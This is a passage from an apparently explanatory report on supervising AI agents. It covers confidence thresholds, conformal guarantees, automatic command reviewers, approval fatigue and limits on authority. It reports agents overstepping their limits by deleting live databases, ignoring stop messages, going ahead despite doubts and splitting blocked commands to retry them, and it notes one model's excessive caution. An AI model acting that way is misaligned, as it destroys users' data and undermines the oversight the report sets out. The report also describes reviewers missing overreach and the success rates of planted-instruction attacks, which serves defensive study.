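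| AUROC of stated confidence (first half) | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Share of cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The difference comes from discrimination, or how well stated confidence separates correct answers from errors. If the team had picked cases at random, they would have had to review about 48% of them for either system to reach the 81% they aimed for on the first half. Using stated confidence therefore reduced the share of cases to review by roughly 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 but only about 9 for GPT-5.4. Accuracy was a poor guide to this reduction because it had almost no correlation with AUROC across the 16 systems.

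The team assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time instead of having clinicians review cases, so no threshold could push reliability above 90%. Comparisons at a single target are also noisy, because many systems use only a few confidence figures and therefore have few possible thresholds. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 and better discrimination, but it needed review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold far exceeded the target. GLM-5.2 failed for the opposite reason. It sent only 10.9% of cases to review and reached an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower end of the interval was 72.5%.

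A target of 76% would also be far too low for dangerous actions. The published figures imply that about 16% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts and about 22% of GPT-5.4's were wrong. Someone can correct a wrong audit verdict later, but an agent with the same error rate should not delete storage volumes.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods choose the threshold by a procedure that comes with a statistical guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used one in KnowNo, an early system that lets a robot controlled by a language model ask for help when an instruction is ambiguous. It works as follows:

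1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The model chooses among the five, and its token probabilities serve as its confidence in each.
3. Before deployment, people mark the right option in a set of sample cases, and the researcher notes the probability that the model gave to it.
4. The researcher sets a cut-off that the right option met in slightly more than the desired share of the sample cases.
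5. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that meets the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose there are 400 sample cases and the desired share is 85%. Multiplying 401 by 0.85 and rounding up gives 341, so the researcher sorts the 400 probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 341st, say 20%, as the cut-off. Someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 30% to the metal one. Both options are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which bowl the person means.

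The guarantee comes from ranking the cases by the probability the model gives to the right option. If the new case comes from the same source as the 400 sample cases, it is equally likely to take any of the 401 places, so its chance of meeting the cut-off is at least 341/401, or 85%. This holds even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, but a model with worse confidence estimates has to ask for help more often. In a kitchen task, GPT-3.5 was biased towards certain answer letters but still reached the target, asking for help in 86% of cases compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

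The guarantee is an average over cases. If four in five cases are easy, a robot that is right in 95% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones reaches 85% overall, so a user facing a hard case is not guaranteed 85%. The basic guarantee also averages over possible sets of sample cases, and an unlucky set can make the cut-off too lax. Ren and colleagues made the cut-off stricter so that the target would hold with 99% probability over the choice of samples.

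**The argument about ranks fails when the tasks change.** It depends on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration sample, and they no longer do if a company calibrates an agent on clean-ups of test folders and then uses it on live databases. Reweighting the sample can partly correct for this. If an app accounts for 10% of the sample cases but 30% of actual use, each of its cases counts three times. Reweighting cannot help with an app that is missing from the sample.

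**The guarantee also fails when the agent's actions change what it sees next.** An agent that deletes the wrong folder may then face a situation unlike any sample case. Ren and colleagues handle this by calibrating on whole tasks, scoring each task by the lowest probability assigned to the right option at any step. Guaranteeing each step separately would give much weaker protection. As Lin and colleagues point out, the risks may add up if nobody knows how errors at different steps are linked, so a 1% risk per step guarantees only that the risk over 50 steps is at most 50%.

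A related problem arises when a developer updates the agent's policy, meaning how it chooses actions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, and adds a margin that grows with the difference between the two policies.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one. It does this because choosing the boldest new policy that looks safe on old data would again risk the winner's curse. The method starts with a strict limit and loosens it only while the estimated risk, corrected for the small sample, stays within the user's tolerance.

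The method requires the probability each policy assigns to each action, which companies using a closed model often cannot see. It also assumes the environment itself stays the same. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) objects that this guarantee again holds only on average, so the risk can exceed the limit for a particular set of calibration data.

### Conformal thresholds for phone agents

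*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to agents that operate a phone. One model scores the risk of each proposed tap or typed text, given the current screen and the user's original goal. The action goes ahead unless its risk exceeds a conformal threshold. If it does, a second model decides whether to ask the user to confirm, have the agent reconsider, or abort.

The paper describes a setting of 1% as meaning that, on average, at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. However, its formula divides the number of harmful autonomous actions by the number of all proposed actions, including those the system holds back. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out only 200 autonomously, ten harmful actions among those 200 would satisfy the limit, although they make up 5% of its autonomous actions. Anyone using such a guarantee should check which actions the percentage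 covers.

On 150 tasks designed to invite harm, the system's decisions about when to intervene had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false alarms) of 85%, compared with 44% for a general-purpose model used as a critic. But 4.4% of its steps were still harmful, slightly more than the 3.6% for AutoGLM, a phone agent without this protection. GPT-5's harm rate was 0.4%, but it handled only 37.5% of the tasks correctly, compared with 79.8% for the new system. Feng and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low harm rate to excessive caution or giving up early. On 150 harmless tasks, their system intervened needlessly 0.4% of the time.

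### Choosing a response to doubt

Asking a person is only one of the things that an agent can do when its confidence is too low.

| Response | When it fits | In the clean-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | The missing fact is on record somewhere | Open the folder and read a few files |
| Ask a precise question | Only the user knows what the request meant | "Should I also delete data from the checkout trial?" |
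| Take a reversible step | The job can proceed without a final commitment | Move the folder to an archive for 30 days |
| Hand over | Someone else is more likely to get it right | Pass the folder to the colleague who runs the checkout page |
| Stop | No other response would help, and halting is safe | Leave the folder alone and report it |

How an agent should respond to doubt depends partly on the source of that doubt. Searching cannot settle what a user meant by a vague request, and asking users about facts they may not know wastes their attention. Lin and colleagues also explain why an agent should hand over a decision when the other person's expected loss, plus the burden of asking, is lower than its own, rather than simply handing over the cases where it is least sure. An agent that is 70% sure which database is obsolete gains nothing by asking an engineer who would be right 60% of the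 time.

An agent can choose a question by how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty, but the most informative question is not always the most useful. Suppose a request has four equally likely meanings, and only one of them includes deleting the folder `checkout-test`. A yes-or-no question that separates the meanings into two pairs yields one bit of information, while a question that singles out one meaning yields about 0.81 bits on average. The agent should still ask about the meaning that includes deletion, because the answer decides whether it deletes the folder.

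The choice of response can matter as much as the threshold. Feng and colleagues' system uses a model to choose between confirming, reconsidering and aborting. When they replaced that model with fixed rules, the system exceeded its 5% harm limit at every threshold they tried. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), another system for agents with tools, can respond in similar ways, by abstaining, searching again, using a safer tool or referring the case to a person. It finds the thresholds that meet the risk limit, then chooses among them partly by how rarely they interrupt the work, since a rule that refers every case to a person may be safe but is useless.

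### Whether asking helps

Asking questions can greatly improve an agent's results when the user has information that the agent lacks. Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's preferences, which the instructions only partly revealed. Over 50 trials with a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of the tasks with help, compared with 38% when it always took its most likely option. To get this close to its target, it needed help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials.

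A simpler method keeps the most likely options until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. When Ren and colleagues tuned it to make equally good plans, it asked for help at 72% of the steps. In simulation, they also had the model state whether it was certain. This sometimes worked well, but the user could not set the error rate.

These results probably overstate the benefit in ordinary work. Ren and colleagues simulated the person's preferences and assumed the person always answered correctly. Their guarantee also does not cover errors in the robot's vision and movements.

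Some agents ask too rarely. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark in which robotic agents showed a "yes-man" pattern, going ahead despite doubts about what they were seeing or whether an action was physically safe. Even a model with a usable estimate of its uncertainty may therefore need a fixed rule outside the model to act on that estimate.

An agent that delays asking may learn more about whether it needs help, but each step it takes in the meantime may be impossible to undo. An agent planning a clean-up should therefore resolve any doubts about a deletion before it starts.

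### Why stopping partway can cause damage

Stopping partway through a task can leave a system in a worse state than either finishing or never starting, so it is not always the safe choice. Suppose an agent is moving customer accounts from one database to another, and it stops after removing 400 accounts from the old one but before adding them to the new one. Those customers cannot log in, even though the agent carried out each step correctly.

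In a milder case, an agent in a simulated company renamed its own account "Alex Turner". According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, nobody restored the name before the run ended, so the company's directory stayed wrong afterwards.

Restarting an agent from an earlier saved state does not reverse what it has already done elsewhere, so it may send the same payment twice. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching an identifier to each request, which lets the receiving service discard duplicates. But a restarted agent writes its request again, and if the wording or amount changes, an identifier derived from the new request may not match the original one.

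Restarting may also repeat the original mistake. Of the 95 failed runs in that study, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

An instruction to stop should therefore specify what state the agent must leave things in. For the database move, the agent could copy and verify each account before removing the original, so it can stop between accounts without harm. Where that is impossible, someone has to decide before the run whether an interrupted agent should finish the current unit of work or undo it. In either case, the agent should keep a list of completed actions outside its own memory, so whoever takes over knows what it has done.

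### Errors made with full confidence

Every rule in this section fails when the agent is wrong and fully confident. In the worked example, eight errors remain at the strictest threshold, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% would not remove them if the agent gave all eight a confidence of 100%. The problem is common in practice. In the clinical test by Chatrath and colleagues, Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence figures, and it could reach the 76% target only by sending every case to review.

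Conformal methods have the same weakness. KnowNo's robot acts without asking only when a single option remains, so it makes a mistake without asking whenever that option is wrong. The conformal guarantee limits how often this happens on average but cannot identify the cases.

The remedy is to trigger some checks by the type of action, whatever the agent's confidence. Before any deletion, a program can read the actual state of the system and compare it with what the request implies:

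- Does the item's unique identifier match the one that the user or the task named?
- Which environment does it belong to, and is that environment within the scope?
- When did anyone last change or read it, and does any running service depend on it?
- Does a recent backup exist in a separate place, and has a test restored it successfully?

The second check would have been enough to stop the PocketOS deletion, because a program that found "production" could have blocked the command however sure the agent was. In the `checkout-test` case, the third check might have found records that a live service was still writing.

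The comparison should happen immediately before the action, because the state can change after an earlier check. Where possible, a program should make the final comparison. Among the controls that could have addressed most of the errors it studied, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists checking beliefs against the environment and having independent judges read the unused evidence. But the model that annotated the runs made this assessment, and nobody tested the controls. Some agents in those runs carried on after acknowledging contrary evidence, so just showing an agent the word "production" may not stop it.

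These checks catch only mistakes that someone thought to look for. A folder of customer records that no service has used for a year, with an old name and no marked owner, would pass the first three. The fourth would still block the deletion if there were no backup, even if the agent didn't know what the folder contained.

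## Approving and interrupting actions at machine speed

Where fixed checks are not enough, a person or another model has to judge an agent's actions as they come up. This reviewer can make the agent wait for approval before it acts, or interrupt it while it is working.

When an agent needs approval, it waits for a reviewer to answer, so a slow review only delays the action, but a careless one lets a harmful action through. A supervisor who interrupts a running agent may decide correctly but too late. Interruption is useful when harm builds up over many actions, or when someone can undo what the agent has done so far, but not against a single destructive command like the one at PocketOS.

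### Measuring intervention time

A company can measure its intervention time with a drill. It gives an agent a clean-up task in an isolated copy of its systems, along with an inventory that wrongly lists several hundred live folders as rubbish. The people on duty know that drills take place, but not when. The intervention time has four parts, shown here with invented figures for an agent that takes 10 actions a minute.

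| Part | Ends when | Minutes | Wrong deletions meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Someone sees that something is wrong | 21 | 210 |
| Deciding | Someone with the authority to stop the agent decides to do so | 6 | 60 |
| Sending the stop | The agent issues no more commands | 1 | 10 |
| Ending queued actions | The last command already issued has finished, or someone has cancelled it | 2 | 20 |

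The total matches the 30 minutes and 300 actions in the earlier example. Halving the time to notice would prevent 105 deletions, while halving the time to send the stop would prevent only 5, so better alerts would help this company more than a faster stop button.

Queued actions are easy to forget when measuring how long it takes to stop an agent. The agent may have passed a long list of deletions to another program, scheduled a job for later or started other agents, and ending its own program may cancel none of these. The measurement should therefore continue until the last deletion takes effect, even if the agent stops earlier.

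During the drill, the people on duty should use the stop method they would use in a real emergency. The model may ignore a message telling it to stop, like those the Meta director sent while her agent deleted her emails. Ending the model's program or withdrawing its credentials works even then, so the drill should time those methods too.

Response times measured on a Tuesday morning are a poor guide to those on a Saturday night, so a company should repeat the drill at awkward hours and plan around the slowest results. Responses to a real incident will probably be slower still, because people who expect drills watch more closely than usual.

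### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a fault in an automatic trading system cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the stock market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned it on. The function split each customer's order into smaller ones and should have stopped once it had filled the original. But Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and had never retested the function.

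In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. Knight eventually lost more than $10 million for each minute of trading.

The first warnings came before any harm, when Knight's systems began emailing staff at 8:01 that morning. Nobody acted on the 97 emails, which named the old function, before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

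Deciding what to do probably took most of the remaining time. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the old function on those servers too. If they had disconnected the system first, a wrong diagnosis would only have delayed the repair.

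Knight's system was ordinary software with broad authority, not a learned model. It followed fixed instructions and had no confidence to calibrate, so the case is not evidence about overconfidence, but it shows how much damage speed and authority can do without overconfidence. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the positions were building up, but had not connected it to the flow of orders. At the average rate of trading, the system would have exceeded the limit within about a second. The SEC announced that Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

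### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures on how people supervised agents in ordinary work up to February, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. A turn here lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Typical (median) turn | About 45 seconds |
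| Length exceeded by only 1 turn in 1,000 | Under 25 minutes in October 2025, over 45 minutes in January 2026 |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% among new users, about 9% among experienced ones |
| Actions that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 11% of stops were to get approval. Most user interruptions look like ordinary steering rather than rescues, since users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

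Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. But the figures are also consistent with experienced users interrupting less often per action, because automatic approval probably puts more actions into each turn. For example, a new user who interrupts 5% of turns with 10 actions each would interrupt once per 200 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns with 30 actions each would interrupt once per 333 actions. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who try the product a few times.

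The 0.8% share of irreversible actions comes from a different source, a sample of nearly a million single actions by customers' agents. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

A model made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying records. The staff could not always tell real work from tests, or see whether a customer reviewed the agent's work later. The data also cover only one company's models, and nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering. Above all, the figures show how many interruptions occurred but not whether they came in time.

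### How an automatic reviewer works

Claude Code's automatic reviewer has been the default on most individual and team plans since August, and from version 2.1.283 it is the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three groups. Reading and searching go ahead because they change nothing. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because developers can check them and restore earlier versions. Everything else, including most commands to the operating system, goes to the reviewer, which in March was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

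The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage reviews the action again with written reasoning. The agent receives the reason for any final block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the run ends if nobody is available.

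The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It leaves out the tool output because an attacker may have planted instructions there. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was also worse at catching overeager actions when it received both.

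This design limits what the reviewer can do about honest mistakes, because the reviewer has less evidence than the agent. In the `checkout-test` example, it would receive a request to clean up old test files and a command to delete a folder with "test" in its name. It might still block the command, because the request was vague and the deletion permanent, but it could not find out that the folder held customer records. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts about the environment, such as what unsaved work a command might discard.

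### The March results and the problem of consent

Anthropic first tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions. The full process blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overeager ones. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second stage therefore interrupts less ordinary work but lets more overeager actions through.

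Seventeen per cent of 52 actions is only about nine, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because an employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards.

If 1 in 1,000 of the actions sent for review is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the reviewer would block 83 dangerous ones and 400 harmless ones, and let 17 dangerous ones through. About five in six blocks would be false alarms. That is tolerable because the agent usually needs just one more attempt after a false alarm, but a team that permits irreversible actions has to decide whether it can accept the 17 missed dangerous actions.

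In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tries to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer finds a message that resembles permission and does not check whether it covers such a drastic step. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

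A company that tests its own reviewer should therefore measure how well the reviewer judges consent separately from how well it judges danger. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) has a useful design for this, presenting each of 50 scenarios under four different authorisations. A reviewer that gives an operation the same verdict under all four is ignoring what the user allowed.

### People and the reviewer on the same commands

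In Anthropic's August experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command. They stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell to about 5% after 50 prompts, but the reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. If the two had erred independently, testers would have caught about 16 of them. Some commands seem to have been hard for both to judge, so having a tired person check the commands the reviewer allowed would have raised the total caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

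Caution is warranted because Anthropic has an interest in the result and the testers had no stake in the project. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Developers protecting their own projects would probably do better, though they would also be busier.

The choice of commands probably also favoured the reviewer, because its known weakness is judging consent and clearly dangerous commands mostly don't test that. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in this comparison, so the score cannot distinguish a good reviewer from one that blocks everything, which would score 100%. The decline after 50 prompts might also be partly due to differences between the testers who reached that point and those who met the dangerous command early.

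None of this seems enough to reverse the result for clearly dangerous commands. Even if developers caught three times as many in their own projects, they would stop only 41%. Willison accepts that people cannot be expected to approve actions carefully all day, but points out that the reviewer still missed 11%. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, to test resistance to planted instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. This shows little about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models without one. OpenAI's reviewer in Codex made a larger difference. It lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

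### An independent test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, published in April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested Claude Code's reviewer on requests that could lead an agent to exceed what the user had authorised. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of clean-up and repair work, varying how specific the request was, how many targets it might cover and how much harm a mistake could do. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for a certain ticket, and other jobs on the system have very similar names. They used fixed rules to determine which targets the user had authorised.

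The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took or attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and 115 of the unsafe ones (81%) went ahead. Of the 142 unsafe actions, 51 were edits to project files, which go ahead without review. The reviewer judged the other 91 and let 64 (70%) through.

The reviewer blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it judged and 32% of the safe ones, so on these tasks a block was no evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority. The 32% figure is somewhat too high because agents sometimes split a blocked command into several and tried again, which added to the count.

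The reviewer seemed to respond to how risky an action looked. When the target was a live system instead of a test system, the reviewer blocked 35% of all safe actions, up from 9%, but still missed 75% of unsafe actions, down from 88%. Ji and colleagues argue that checking whether a job belongs to the user would require information about the environment, which the reviewer, by design, does not receive. The `checkout-test` case shows the same weakness.

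The results of the published tests differ so much mainly because the tests ask different things.

| Test | Dangerous actions judged | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, March: invented data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August: clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, April: ambiguous requests | 91 | 70% | 32% |

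Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They ran each prompt once, with one model, in four invented settings. A second model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since April, and its miss rate in ordinary work is unlikely to be as high as 70%. But "cancel my old jobs" is an ordinary request, and a company with a shared system should assume the reviewer may not correctly identify whose jobs they are.

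### What flagged sessions can show

Real sessions would be better evidence than any of these tests, and Anthropic provides some. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer.

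These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. The percentages above would then give 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 with the automatic reviewer, so the automatic mode would have caused more harm despite its lower percentage. The safety systems might well flag the two modes at different rates, for instance if they also flag attempts that the reviewer has blocked.

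Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The sample includes only accounts that agreed to share their data. A fair comparison would assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions, or at least in a random sample.

### Why people approve so much

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This contrast suggests that people engage with an agent's proposals when they can understand them. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a careful person would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

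Many approval prompts are hard to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 partly to the way people reviewed actions. In 80 reports, users had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any command.

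Frequent prompts also lead people to give permission in advance. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some system commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A product that infers what its users want from their past approvals may therefore learn from poor decisions.

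People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They read plain descriptions instead of commands and spent about eight seconds on each prompt. The session was also too short to tire them, and doubtful actions came up often enough to give them reason to stay alert. Even so, 12 of 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet without having been asked to.

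Yan also tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. Participants could allow, forbid or require a prompt for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose a prompt for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected, but the study cannot establish this. Yan also assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomising.

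A third group had an automatic reviewer that handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach cases, slightly less than the group that saw all 18 prompts did. Removing eight easy prompts did not make people noticeably better at judging the hard ones, at least in a session this short.

A good approval prompt would describe the action's effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from a mistake. In the folder example, "Delete `checkout-test`: 1,240 files, last changed this morning, no backup" would give a developer three reasons to hesitate that the bare command omits.

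### The case that agents push people out of oversight

One response to approval fatigue is to hand routine approvals to a model. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that this treats human weakness as fixed when the design of agents partly causes it. Users have to pursue their own task while supervising an agent that produces material faster than they can read it. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill and situational awareness they need to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a system that works better leaves its operator less prepared for when it fails.

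They add that the damage could feed back into the models. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, tired users who approve anything fluent will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Agents shaped by this feedback would become harder to supervise without anyone intending it.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Claude sessions there spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. As agents get faster, each human decision holds up more work, so the pressure to remove people grows. Pistillo and colleagues argue that reviewers then have to choose between approving work they have not examined and leaving the review to more agents.

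The testers' results strongly support the claim about fatigue, but the claim that supervising agents erodes skill rests largely on evidence from other kinds of work, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often points in the other direction, although they may do so only because their turns are longer.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions while the run continues. Another is that clearer explanations will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong and that tired people don't read them closely. A third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, which they regard as an unproven assumption.

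Their proposals include letting the agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole, rotating reviewers, and making sure reviewers do not gain from approving quickly. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. This monitoring can turn into surveillance of employees, and people may learn to wait a few seconds before clicking "approve".

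Planted errors test reviewers more directly. The company occasionally shows a dangerous command that will never run and records whether the reviewer stops it. Reliable results need many trials, because a reviewer who catches 3 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Pooling a team's results makes more sense than grading individuals.

A company can use an automatic reviewer and still follow most of this advice. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But the person who takes over after three blocks in a row may not have followed the run at all, which is the situation Bainbridge described. The handover should show the user's request, the blocked commands, why each was blocked and what the agent has already changed. The company should also plant some of its test errors in these handovers, because a person's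 record on routine prompts may not predict how well they handle a rare emergency.

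## Limiting authority and speed, and widening them with evidence

People and automatic reviewers both approve some harmful actions, so a company also needs limits that hold when the agent and its reviewer are wrong. The earlier rough estimate of harm multiplies four quantities: actions per minute, minutes until the agent stops, chance of error per action and loss per error. Each technical limit lowers one of these quantities, though none lowers the chance of error.

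| Limit | What it lowers | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials that expire | Loss per error | Setup, and delays when a task needs more access | The agent finds a broader credential, or the access outlasts the task |
| Separate test and live systems | Loss per error | A second system to maintain | Someone leaves a live credential in the test system |
| Delayed deletion | Loss per error | Storage, and waiting when data has to go at once | Nobody notices before the delay ends |
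| Backups the agent cannot reach | Loss per error | Storage and regular restore tests | The backup is old or incomplete |
| Spending caps | Loss per error | Blocked purchases | The agent makes many payments, each below the cap |
| Rate limits | Actions per minute | Slower work | One command changes thousands of items |
| Automatic halts | Minutes until the agent stops | Interrupted work | The trigger is too high or measures the wrong thing |

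The agent in the earlier example wrongly deletes 300 folders, at 10 a minute, in the 30 minutes that people need to stop it. A limit of two deletions a minute reduces this to 60, but a legitimate clean-up of 300 folders takes two and a half hours instead of half an hour. A halt after every 20 deletions reduces the damage to 20 folders, but interrupts the legitimate clean-up 14 times. With delayed deletion, the agent still requests 300 deletions, but people can cancel them all before they take effect. Neither a rate limit nor a halt would have helped PocketOS, where a single command did all the damage.

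Credentials often last longer than the task that needed them. Rashidi's review describes PORTICO, a system that issues a temporary credential for each part of a task and withdraws it as soon as that part ends. The review also covers a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public projects. An automated search could evade 69% to 98.6% of the lists, depending on the type of bypass. Many different commands can delete the same data, so it is safer to list what the agent may do and have the service that holds the data enforce that list. The list may still be wrong, and Rashidi notes that the enforcement methods in the review do not address mistakes by the person who writes the policy, such as granting a credential more power than intended.

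Keeping systems separate also requires more than an instruction to the agent. Ghanem reports that after Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in 2025, the company made the separation of development and live data automatic, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

### Trading halts as an older example

Stock exchanges have slowed automated systems for decades. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, these first restricted computer-generated orders and eventually halted all trading. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, gives the current thresholds as falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close.

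The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study published by the exchanges' trade association, found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. It also looked for a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so trigger it, but found that traders held back. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy was less sure of this, because prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold. Four halts in one month are a small sample, and nobody can observe what prices would have done without them.

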